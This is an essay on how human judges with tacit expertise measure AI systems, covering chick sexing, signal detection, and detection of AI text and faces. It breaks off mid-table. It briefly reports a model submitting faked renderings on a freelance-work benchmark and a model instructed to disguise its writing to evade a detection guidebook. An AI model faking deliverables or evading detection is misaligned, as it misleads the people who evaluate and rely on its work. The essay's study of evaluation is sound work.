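# Tacit human expertise as an instrument in AI evaluation

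## What tacit expertise is, and how a person can serve as a measuring instrument

Tacit expertise is skill in judging that a person can demonstrate but cannot fully put into words. Experienced physicians have it, as do wine tasters and taxonomists who can identify an insect at a glance. AI evaluation, which measures what AI systems can do and where they fail, relies heavily on it. A computer can check some outputs by itself, for example by running tests on a program, but a person usually has to judge an essay, a floor plan, a medical answer or a research proposal. A person whose verdicts are used to measure an AI system is a judge, and serves as a measuring instrument much as a thermometer does in a laboratory. Laboratories check their thermometers against known temperatures, but a judge is harder to check, particularly one who cannot explain the verdict. Psychologists were working on this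 problem long before AI systems existed.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work, and scores them by verdicts of this kind. It uses 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, game development and audio production, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work that a human professional delivered. An AI agent gets the same brief and files. The researchers first tried to grade the results with rubrics, written lists of criteria for each project, but found these were often inadequate because a design could meet the listed criteria and still fail professional standards. So they ask human evaluators one broad question, whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, take about 11 minutes on average and write a justification,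 but the score depends only on the majority verdict of three evaluators. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

Scores have risen a lot since then. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reported 16.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The July update also tested language models as judges in place of people. After calibration on older models, these automated judges put the models in roughly the right order but overrated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D-modelling task, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked renderings, which only someone who opened the 3D file and inspected the geometry could detect. The Center for AI Safety, which built the index with the data company Scale AI, kept its human evaluators. The index therefore still depends on people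 judging work as a reasonable client would, a standard nobody has managed to write out.

### What people know and cannot tell

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from ordinary skills. A cyclist knows how to ride but may have no idea, or the wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. People recognise a familiar face but can only describe it in terms that would fit millions of others. Medical students learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks but still have to learn to recognise them by seeing patients.

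Polanyi explains tacit knowledge in terms of attention. Someone who recognises a face attends to the face and relies on its many details without attending to them. He calls the person's knowledge of the face "focal" and their knowledge of the details "subsidiary". The details are tacit to the extent that the person cannot say what they are. Shifting attention to the details disrupts the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. If the same is true of judging, making a judge tick a dozen boxes before giving a verdict may change the verdict.

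He also cites experiments by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed some of the syllables with an electric shock. The participants soon came to anticipate the shocks, but when asked which syllables brought them on, they named the wrong ones. The accuracy of their explanations would therefore have been a poor guide to the accuracy of their predictions, and vice versa.

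Polanyi argues that a skill can be tacit even if motion studies can break it down into its parts, because the performer had the skill before the study and could not describe it then. The analysis also tends to be incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the parts must still discover how to coordinate them.

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that the one term covers several different things. In the 1970s he visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. As *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on his work, recounts, no scientist succeeded from written sources alone. Some who copied a working design gave their laser a suitably short top lead without knowing that the lead's inductance mattered. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, now sorts such cases by what keeps the knowledge from being explicit:

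- Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or it does not occur to an expert that the other person needs telling.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Science could in principle spell it out, even if a rider could not use the result.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living among others who have it. Machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but how far a loaf may deviate and still be acceptable is for the community to settle. Collins sees no way to make this kind explicit "as far as we can foresee", and he is careful to add that he is not making a prophecy.

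The kinds of tacit expertise usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them, which is a problem for anyone who employs judges. The Remote Labor Index seems to involve at least two. Knowing to open the model file and check that the renderings match it is relational, because one line of instruction would pass it on. A sense of what a reasonable client will accept looks much more like the baker's tolerance.

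The critical essay objects that Collins describes tasks when he means to describe knowledge. He counts cycling as less tacit once a robot could ride by following a formula, but the robot would not make a human cyclist any better able to explain how to ride. The objection matters for AI evaluation because a program may well come to match an expert's verdicts. That would be good evidence that the material contains usable cues, but the expert might be no better able to name them than before.

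### The chick sexers

A well-known experiment on poultry workers gives a partial answer to how much of an expert's unexplained skill would fit on a sheet of paper. Egg producers want to pick out the female chicks on the day they hatch. The visible difference is in the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead inside the vent. Professional sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each bead for about half a second. Many say they do not know how they decide, and Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* repeats one sexer's remark that "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

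Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the sexers were seeing. Biederman had puzzled over a published set of 18 photographs, on and off, for almost two decades without working out the difference. The two psychologists then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each photograph that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they found a simple contrast. The bead is convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. (Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so the trade had not been entirely silent on the matter.)

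Biederman and Shiffrar recruited 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chicks, who sorted the 18 photographs by intuition and got no feedback. One group then spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet and sorted the photographs again in a new order. Five professionals, who averaged 24 years of full-time work, sorted the same photographs. The researchers had deliberately included rare and difficult types, so they also calculated what each group would have scored if the types had appeared as often as they do in real flocks.

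| Group | Correct on the 18 photographs | Correct when weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

A second try did not explain the gain: 16 novices who repeated the test without the sheet went from 59.0% to 54.1%.

The pattern of errors is more informative than the averages. Biederman and Shiffrar computed the share of each group that got each photograph right, then correlated those shares across the 18 photographs. The correlation between novices and professionals was .21 before instruction and .82 afterwards. The novices began to miss the photographs that the professionals tended to miss, as one would expect if both groups were now using the same cue.

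For these pictures, a large part of the visual judgment could be put into a few sentences, and none of the professionals recalled seeing such diagrams in training. The result doesn't show that a minute of reading replaces years of practice. The professionals were working under a handicap, since with a live chick they can press and release the bead and watch its shape change. The novices didn't know how to open a vent without hurting the bird. The correlation also comes from only 18 pictures and five professionals, and when the researchers split the professionals at random into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at just .57.

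The sheet did not cover the rare birds. Chick sexers estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, and then about 3.3 years, at roughly a million birds a year, to reach their best level of 99.4%. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that much of the later learning involves configurations where the bead's shape is not apparent and the sexer has to match the chick to a remembered type. One sexer said there were 45 types for each sex, while another had heard of more than a thousand.

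### Unstated and unstatable knowledge

Much of the skill of chick sexing can be explained, but before 1987 no one had explained it to novices in a usable form. An outsider could easily have thought it was impossible to explain, because experts say "I just see it" both when a skill can't be explained and when it just hasn't been explained yet.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a similar case from an intensive care ward for newborns. Nurses could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers interviewed them in detail about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later team confirmed the cues with nurses at another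 hospital and wrote a training programme for new staff.

Horsey goes further and argues that even judgments that feel like a single impression rest on separate cues that people can't find by introspection. His evidence is that fluent readers believe they take in whole words at a glance, yet when psychologists asked "Is it a flower?" and flashed the word "rows", which sounds like "rose", people often said yes. They must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing. This is decent evidence about reading, and it is a plausible guess that other skills work the same way. Even if they all do, the list of cues might be too long for anyone to use, or might shift with context, as Collins expects collective knowledge to.

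So what an expert says or can't say about a rubric is weak evidence of whether one is possible or complete. The chick study suggests a better test, which is to give novices the written rule and see whether they reproduce the expert's verdicts, including the mistakes. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) takes up the same question for AI outputs and measures how much of people's preferences written criteria miss.

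### When an intuition deserves trust

A judge who cannot state the cues behind their judgments may still have learned good ones, or may have learned nothing. Kahneman, known for documenting errors of intuition, and Klein, known for studying fire commanders whose intuitions work, set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which the available cues have a stable relation to what happens next, and prolonged practice in that environment with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

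Chick sexing meets both conditions about as well as any trade could. The anatomy stays the same, and sexers who disagreed about a bird cut it open on the spot to check. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct chick and deducted 35 cents for each error, so a sexer with accuracy below about 97% would have owed money. Stock picking and long-range political forecasting fail the regularity condition, and Kahneman and Klein see no reason to trust anyone's intuition in those fields, however experienced the person is.

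Misleading feedback can be worse than none. "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" retells the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease himself, so the results seemed to confirm his hunches.

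People who judge AI output often get little feedback. An evaluator for the Remote Labor Index decides whether a reasonable client would accept the work, but no real client then accepts or refuses it. Regularity is also doubtful, since a new model may lack the habits by which judges recognised the old one. Nor can judges safely rely on expertise in a related task. Kahneman and Klein note that auditors do well with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less well with signs of fraud, and they believe that such uneven expertise is typical of most professions.

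Judges' confidence is not a reliable sign of skill, because people have no inner marker that separates an intuition based on skill from one based on a mental shortcut. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can produce a strong conviction. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced that he could foresee how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but his conviction remained. Weather forecasters and engineers seem to know their own limits better, perhaps because they learn of their errors quickly and suffer consequences for them. A judge's confidence may therefore be informative, but someone has to check whether it is for the judges and the task at hand.

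### Measures of a judge

Suppose an editor serves as a discriminator, a judge who tries to tell AI output from human output. The organisers mix 100 AI texts with 100 human ones and record which are which, so every text is a known-answer item. The editor labels 84 of the AI texts and 16 of the human texts as AI, giving a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%. Neither figure means much without the other, since a person who answers "AI" every time has a true positive rate of 100%.

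Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. The editor's d′ is therefore about 2, while guessing would give 0. The formula assumes that each text gives the editor a stronger or weaker impression of machine authorship. The impressions from human texts form one bell curve and those from AI texts form another of the same width, and d′ is the distance between the peaks. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the editor answers "AI". A common formula for it, c = −½ [z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)], gives 0 for this editor and a positive number for anyone more reluctant to answer "AI".

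Suppose a cautious colleague labels only 50 of the AI texts and 2 of the human texts as AI. The colleague's d′ is 2.05, practically the same as the editor's, but c is about 1. Raw accuracy makes the colleague look worse, at 74% against 84%. If only 50 of 1,000 texts came from an AI, however, the bolder editor would catch 42 of them and wrongly accuse 152 human writers, while the cautious colleague would catch 25 and accuse 19. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a false accusation does. Some chick sexers also favored one answer when unsure, putting doubtful chicks with the males to hide possible mistakes.

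Many evaluations have no answer key, so organisers report agreement, meaning how often two judges give the same verdict. The difficulty is that judges agree by chance as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each pass 80 out of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 76. If they had passed answers at random at those rates, they would on average both have passed 64 and both have failed 4, agreeing on 68. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved, which here is (.76 − .68) / (1 − .68), or .25.

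The gap between raw agreement and kappa widens when most answers get the same verdict. If the graders had each passed 90 of the 100 answers and agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa only .11, even though they agreed more often than before. For this reason, Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, warns against comparing kappas across studies with different base rates. By a common rule of thumb, values from .41 to .60 are moderate and anything above .60 is substantial, but judges who agree at quite different rates can get the same label.

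The Remote Labor Index has the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement on whether work passes, at a time when almost nothing passed. If that figure describes pairs of evaluators who each passed 3% of the work, kappa is .04. If each passed 5%, it is .41, and if each passed 40%, as may soon be typical for the best agents, it would be .88. (The researchers themselves expect raw agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.)

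Validity is how closely verdicts track what they are meant to measure, and agreement between judges doesn't guarantee it. All five professional sexers called one of the photographed female chicks a male, because the camera angle made her concave bead look convex. Stemler adds that drilling judges until they agree can make their ratings less independent, which threatens validity. Organisers can test validity directly with an answer key. Without one, they can look for particular kinds of error, as Mazeika and colleagues do when they audit every AI deliverable that evaluators marked as a success. The audit removes false positives but leaves any false negatives in place.

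Judges can see the same thing and still have low agreement. In Stemler's example, one judge gives a set of essays a 3 and another gives the same essays a 1. If the second judge always scores two points lower, the two never agree but rank every essay identically, and adding two points to the second judge's scores makes them match. The automated judges of the Remote Labor Index made a similar error. Their scores were in roughly the right order but much too high.

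Correcting a judge's level requires knowing the true level. A judge is well calibrated when their stated confidence, or their strictness, matches the true frequencies. A grader who passes 80 answers out of 100 when 60 deserve it is too lenient. An editor who claims to be 90% sure about each of 50 texts should be right about 45 or so, and is overconfident if they are right about only 35. Good calibration does not imply skill. If half the texts in a pile come from an AI, an editor who cannot tell which ones and gives every text a 50% chance of being AI-written is perfectly calibrated.

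## People who can spot AI-written text and AI-made faces

People who judge whether something is AI-made are the easiest judges to check, because every item can have a known answer. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) used articles of known origin to test whether anyone can reliably recognise AI writing. Earlier work had mostly concluded that untrained readers can't, although a few individuals did very well.

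### Five freelancers and 300 articles

Russell and colleagues started with 150 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the New York Times and Scientific American. For each article, a language model wrote a counterpart from the title, subtitle, target length and name of the publication. The researchers divided the 300 articles into five batches of 60, half human and half AI. They paid freelancers on Upwork $2 an article to label each one as human or AI, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, highlight the telling passages and explain their decision in a paragraph. The freelancers did not know that the articles came in pairs or which of their answers were right.

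The first batch, with AI articles by GPT-4o, went to five people with varied backgrounds. Four of them did not use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing, and performed near chance. The fifth edited AI text every day and got almost everything right. So the researchers hired four more freelancers with similar backgrounds to the fifth, and all four did about as well on the same batch.

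The four non-experts had a true positive rate of 56.7% and a false positive rate of about 52%, so they labeled human writing as AI-generated almost as often as they correctly identified AI text. The five experts averaged 92.7% and about 4%. These group averages give a d′ of roughly 0.1 for the non-experts and 3.2 for the experts. The groups were much closer in confidence, with the non-experts at 4.03 out of 5 and the experts at 4.39, so asking candidates how confident they were would have been a poor way to screen them.

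Only the experts judged the other four batches, which were meant to be harder. One used a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another used paraphrased GPT-4o articles. The last two used o1-pro, a reasoning model OpenAI released during the study, first with the ordinary prompt and then with detailed instructions for disguising its style. The table gives each expert's true positive rate in per cent, with the false positive rate in brackets.

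| Source of the AI articles | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7 (3.3) | 96.7 (0) | 86.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (6.7) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 (0) | 80.0 (30.0) | 100 (0) | 96.7 (13.3) | 93.3 (6.7) | 100 (0) |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 (0) | 86.7 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
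| o1-pro | 96.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (10.0) | 16.7 (0) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 96.7 (0) |
| o1-pro, disguised | 90.0 (23.3) | 86.7 (10.0) | 0 (3.3) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |

The majority verdict missed one article out of 300 and never accused a human writer. Individually the experts were much less steady. Expert 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro uses plenty of both. Expert 2 leaned heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses and had no experience with Claude, whose favourite words are different. (Three of the others were also new to Claude and still caught at least 96.7% of its articles.)

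The panel's majority vote held up despite Expert 3's errors because the other experts relied on different cues. Expert 3 called every AI article in the disguised batch human, so a correct majority needed three of the remaining four votes. If those four had erred independently, each at their own rate, the majority would have been correct on about 29 of the 30 AI articles. It was correct on all 30. If Expert 2 had shared Expert 3's blind spot, the expected number would have dropped to about 25. A majority vote therefore protects against one judge with a bad cue, but much less against a bad cue that several judges share.

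Five people are a small panel to generalise from. The first was labelled an expert for doing well on the first batch, so that score is partly a product of selection. The four later recruits are better evidence, because the researchers picked them for their background and they then did well. Still, if only half of all such freelancers were good at this, all four would do well one time in sixteen. The later batches contained fresh articles, so luck on the first batch can't explain the panel's success on them. The study also covers only polished journalism that is either wholly human or wholly generated, and leaves out student essays, social media posts and text that a person and a model wrote together.

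### From explanations to a guidebook

The experts could explain much of how they decided. They cited vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, typically words like "testament" and "crucial". They cited sentence structure in 35.9%, such as a habit of listing exactly three things, and grammar or a lack of originality in roughly a quarter. Non-experts looked at some of the same features but misread them. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true. No single expert noticed every sign. Only Expert 1 noticed the recurring names Emily and Sarah, although at least one of them appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles.

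Before the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 to write down the clues they looked for, and merged the answers into a guidebook. To make the disguised batch, they gave the guidebook to o1-pro and told it to write articles that would get past a reader who followed it. They also gave the guidebook to GPT-4o and o1 and asked these models to judge the articles.

The guidebook helped GPT-4o a little. Without it, the model caught 71.3% of the AI articles and mislabeled 6.7% of the human-written ones as AI. With the guidebook and step-by-step reasoning, those rates rose to 78.0% and 10.7%. Most of the gain came on the undisguised o1-pro articles, while GPT-4o caught one in 30 of the disguised ones. With the guidebook, o1 almost stopped mislabeling human-written articles, but it also caught fewer AI articles.

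This resembles the chick-sexing experiment, with a language model in the novice's place, but the result was far less impressive. One reason could be that the experts had left things out. The disguised articles offer some support for this, since o1-pro wrote them using the guidebook and four of the five experts still caught nearly all of them. The experts noticed that these articles kept attaching titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." to people's names, perhaps a side effect of avoiding the stock names. So they could find new clues in unfamiliar text that a fixed list would not include.

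The other reason could be that GPT-4o was poor at judging prose. Later results suggest this mattered a great deal. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models a simple prompt with no guidebook and asked who had written the prose of 860 documents. GPT-4o scored 55% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94%. GPT-4o's failure is therefore weak evidence about how much of the experts' skill was missing from the guidebook.

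### Newer text and newer detectors

The models in Russell and colleagues' study are now about two years old. Research from 2025 and 2026 has tested many other groups, mostly with discouraging results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a systematic review from 2026, includes a study by Fiedler and Döpke in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, for a d′ of about 0.5. In another study in the review, eight spine surgeons could not tell whether applicants or an AI had written personal statements for a surgical fellowship. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) cites a similar failure by applied linguists who read research abstracts. All these readers had years of practice with the kind of text they were judging, but that practice is different from daily exposure to AI output.

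Short training has not closed the gap. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises the earlier literature and reports that training raised accuracy to only about 55%, even on text by the much older GPT-3.

Readers may sometimes respond to something in a text that measurements don't capture. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half of them that a detector would scan the result. Another 251 people compared the pieces in pairs and picked the warned writer's piece as the human one 54.13% of the time, although the two sets did not differ on any text feature that Tabach measured. The statistical test treats all 1,999 comparisons as independent, but they involve only 21 writers, so one or two who happened to sound natural could have produced the difference.

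The experts' clues may also be features of chatbots' default style, which developers can change. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human prose to prose from models that had only been given a prompt, while 516 general readers rated the AI's writing quality higher. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on selected text, seems to weaken the trained readers' advantage. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes writers who lost confidence that they could recognise AI prose at all after learning that they had favoured the work of models fine-tuned on books. Both results concern preference, so neither measures detection directly. None of these studies repeats the 2025 experiment with frequent users and the models of 2026, so it is unclear how well such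 a panel would do now.

Automatic detectors have become much more accurate. On Russell and colleagues' 300 articles, only the commercial detector Pangram did about as well as the experts' majority vote. Its competitor GPTZero caught 46.7% of the disguised articles, and the open-source Binoculars caught 6.7%. In late 2026, Desai and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models on more than 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the current version of Pangram each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 texts known to be human-written, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram flagged none. One author works at Pangram, and Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer are also authors. Training on the public datasets doesn't seem to explain the result, because accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on stories from after the models were trained.

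Automatic detection is also far cheaper. A panel of five experts costs $10 per article at Russell and colleagues' rates. Desai and colleagues put the price of checking an average-length document at about 38 cents with Pangram and under 3 cents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

The hard cases are now mixed texts. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the best models in the 860-document sample were right only about 80% of the time. Part of the error comes from how this class is defined, since some of its "AI" texts are human texts in which a model changed about 2% of the words. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that, according to Pangram's documentation, the tool is not meant to judge AI translations or reference sections.

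Detectors can fail on unfamiliar material, just as Expert 3 did. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained a range of smaller detectors that were nearly perfect on text like their training data, but every one got worse on text from another source. Two commercial detectors can also differ in how readily they label text as AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles (kappa = .76), but in 108 of the 118 disagreements Pangram labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human. No one knew for certain which articles were AI-written, so the disagreements alone can't show whether Pangram was too strict or GPTZero too lenient.

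Like a chick sexer, a trained AI-text detector gives a verdict without reasons. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the reasons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks up the internal activity of a larger one into many separate features. The researchers had a language model describe each feature in at most 20 words, and kept a feature only if its description was good enough to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other texts. Their detector was a weighted sum of the remaining features.

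A readable version of an AI-text detector, built from the detector's own features, had an F1 score of 96.8 on familiar text, compared with 98.0 for the original. F1 combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were AI-written. On one unfamiliar test set, both scores fell to about 75, but a readable version built from the general language model underneath the detector scored 92.2. In this case, describable clues carried over to new text better than the detector's opaque verdict did. The models were small by current standards, but the experiment is a useful counterexample to the idea that writing down the basis for a judgment must make it less accurate.

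### Super-recognisers and synthetic faces

Russell and colleagues found their experts through relevant experience, whereas psychologists who study synthetic faces have often selected people by ability. Super-recognisers score far above average on tests of remembering and matching real faces, and some police forces already use them. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared 283 super-recognisers with 381 people of typical ability. Each super-recogniser had scored at least two standard deviations above the mean on three tests, none of which involved synthetic faces.

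The synthetic faces came from StyleGAN3, in which one network learns to generate faces that a second network, trained to detect them, misclassifies as photographs. In the main task, participants saw one face at a time and had up to ten seconds to call it real or not real. Some participants first had about five minutes of training. They saw examples of rendering artefacts, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or a strange hairline, then judged ten practice faces with feedback and looked at the examples again. The controls in this table were recruited online. A second control group, from the same volunteer database as the super-recognisers, performed practically the same without training.

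| Group | Synthetic faces caught | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Controls, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

The untrained controls did worse than guessing because they called real faces fake more often than they called fake faces fake. Psychologists call this AI hyperrealism. Systems like StyleGAN tend to produce faces close to the average, which look familiar, and people take familiarity as a sign of a real person. Reliably wrong verdicts are still informative, because they can be reversed. Doing so for the untrained controls would give a d′ of 0.49, well above that of the untrained super-recognisers. An organiser who included faces already known to be real or fake could detect the error and correct for it, but would have to check again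 for every new image generator.

Training raised d′ by 0.71 for super-recognisers and 0.42 for controls, and only the super-recognisers ended up above chance. The two gains did not differ significantly. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers rely on something other than artefacts, because if they already relied on artefacts, training on them would have helped them less than it helped controls. This is plausible, but a non-significant difference between groups of 60 to 76 people is weak evidence for it. The trained and untrained participants were also different people, and the analysis excluded 27 of the 90 untrained super-recognisers for failing attention checks, compared with 7 of the 83 trained ones. A second task, in which participants picked the fake from a pair of faces, gave a similar pattern. Super-recognisers were 54% correct without training and 64% with it, while controls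 were 42% and 48% correct.

Training can also just make people more suspicious. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 184 participants in which trained people caught more synthetic faces than the control group but also rejected more real ones. Gray and colleagues' participants also became more suspicious, as the fall in c shows, but their d′ rose, so they had become better at telling real faces from synthetic ones.

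Gray and colleagues did not pool their participants' verdicts, but they suggest it as a next step and cite conflicting earlier results on whether it helps. *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) tested pooling with 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated controls, who judged 200 faces. Individual super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and controls 50.7%, according to *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026). Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers improved accuracy significantly, but combining controls' answers had no effect.

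Pooling judgements amplifies whatever tendency the judges already have, which explains the difference. If nine judges are each right 57.3% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 67% of the time. If each judge is right 50% of the time, the majority is also right 50% of the time, however many judges there are. If nine judges are each right 42% of the time, like Gray and colleagues' untrained controls in the paired task, their majority would be right only 31% of the time. An organiser therefore needs to know whether the judges are better or worse than chance.

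Dunn and colleagues also give a better account of what super-recognisers see. They used face-recognition software to confirm that the synthetic faces were closer to the average face than the real ones. Super-recognisers tended to call a face artificial when it was close to the average, while controls relied more on how young it looked. Confidence was related to accuracy only among the super-recognisers.

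Other kinds of synthetic face are easier to spot. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 ordinary participants on faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which builds images differently from StyleGAN3. They were right 65.5% of the time, with a d′ of 0.85 after only a few labelled examples. That d′ is higher than the trained super-recognisers' on StyleGAN3 faces, and there was no sign of hyperrealism. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) found a similar accuracy of 65% among 54 people who saw grey, tightly cropped faces. Of these participants, 44% mentioned gut feeling or an emotional reaction, and confidence again had no detectable relation to accuracy. A d′ therefore describes a judge's performance on particular material, and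 can't be assumed to hold for the next generator.

### Experience or ability

Selecting people by experience looks much more powerful in these studies than selecting them by skill with faces. The gap in d′ was about 3 between frequent users of language models and other readers, and 0.5 between untrained super-recognisers and controls. The comparison isn't fair, because an article of several hundred words can contain many more clues than a single face. But some of the difference is probably real. People who write with language models know which text came from the model, so their ordinary work gives them thousands of labelled examples, whereas super-recognisers have a lifetime of practice on real faces but usually no labelled fakes.

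Selecting judges with an ability test works very well when the task is close to what the test measures. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023), seven super-recognisers decided whether pairs of difficult photographs showed the same person. They scored 97%, while forensic examiners, who do this professionally, scored 90% and students scored 82%. With so few people, the difference between the super-recognisers and the examiners could easily be chance, but choosing judges by test or by profession clearly beat taking whoever was available.

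A high score on one test may not predict skill at a different task. Ivory and colleagues had the same people judge faces and synthetic voices, and skill with faces explained about 2% of the variation in skill with voices. Confidence carried over much better, so people who felt sure about faces also felt sure about voices. Dunn told Dolan that some of the best detectors of AI faces in his study were not super-recognisers. A search by face-recognition score would have missed them. Even before synthetic faces became a concern, Ramon, Bobak and White (2019) warned in *Super-recognizers* that no evidence showed that high laboratory scores translate directly into job performance.

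Experience and general ability are only indirect measures of skill at the task, which can be tested directly with items whose answers are known. It makes sense to use either one to choose candidates, then test them on the kind of material they will judge. At Russell and colleagues' rates, a batch of 60 articles costs $120 per candidate. But a pass may not stay valid for long. Expert 3 made no mistakes on the Claude batch, but two batches later caught only 5 of the 30 articles by o1-pro.

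## Interrogators in Turing tests

Unlike Russell and colleagues' freelancers, who judged finished articles, the judge in a Turing test can question whoever wrote the text. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In the standard version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, who both try to seem human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person.

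The result of a Turing test depends on the interrogators as well as the machine, since a machine may fool one group of interrogators and not another. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) point out in *Judging the Judges* that an interrogator needs an accurate idea of how people and machines behave, both to ask revealing questions and to interpret the answers. Turing wrote of an "average interrogator", which Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues means the averaged verdicts of many judges, not one typical person. But an average can hide differences between interrogators. A group would be right 50% of the time if everyone guessed, but also if half were always right and the other half always wrong.

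### The best possible accuracy

If a machine gave the same answers as people, with the same frequencies, no interrogator could do better than guess. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far two sources are from matching like this. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sources' probabilities of producing each possible text. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

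Suppose human and AI texts are equally common and a judge sees one at a time. The best possible judge knows every probability and always names the likelier source. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, shows that even this judge has an error rate of ½(1 − TV), so

best possible accuracy = ½(1 + TV)

As an example, imagine that all answers fall into three kinds:

| Kind of answer | Human source | AI source | Difference |
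|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a typo | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Plain | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Polished | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

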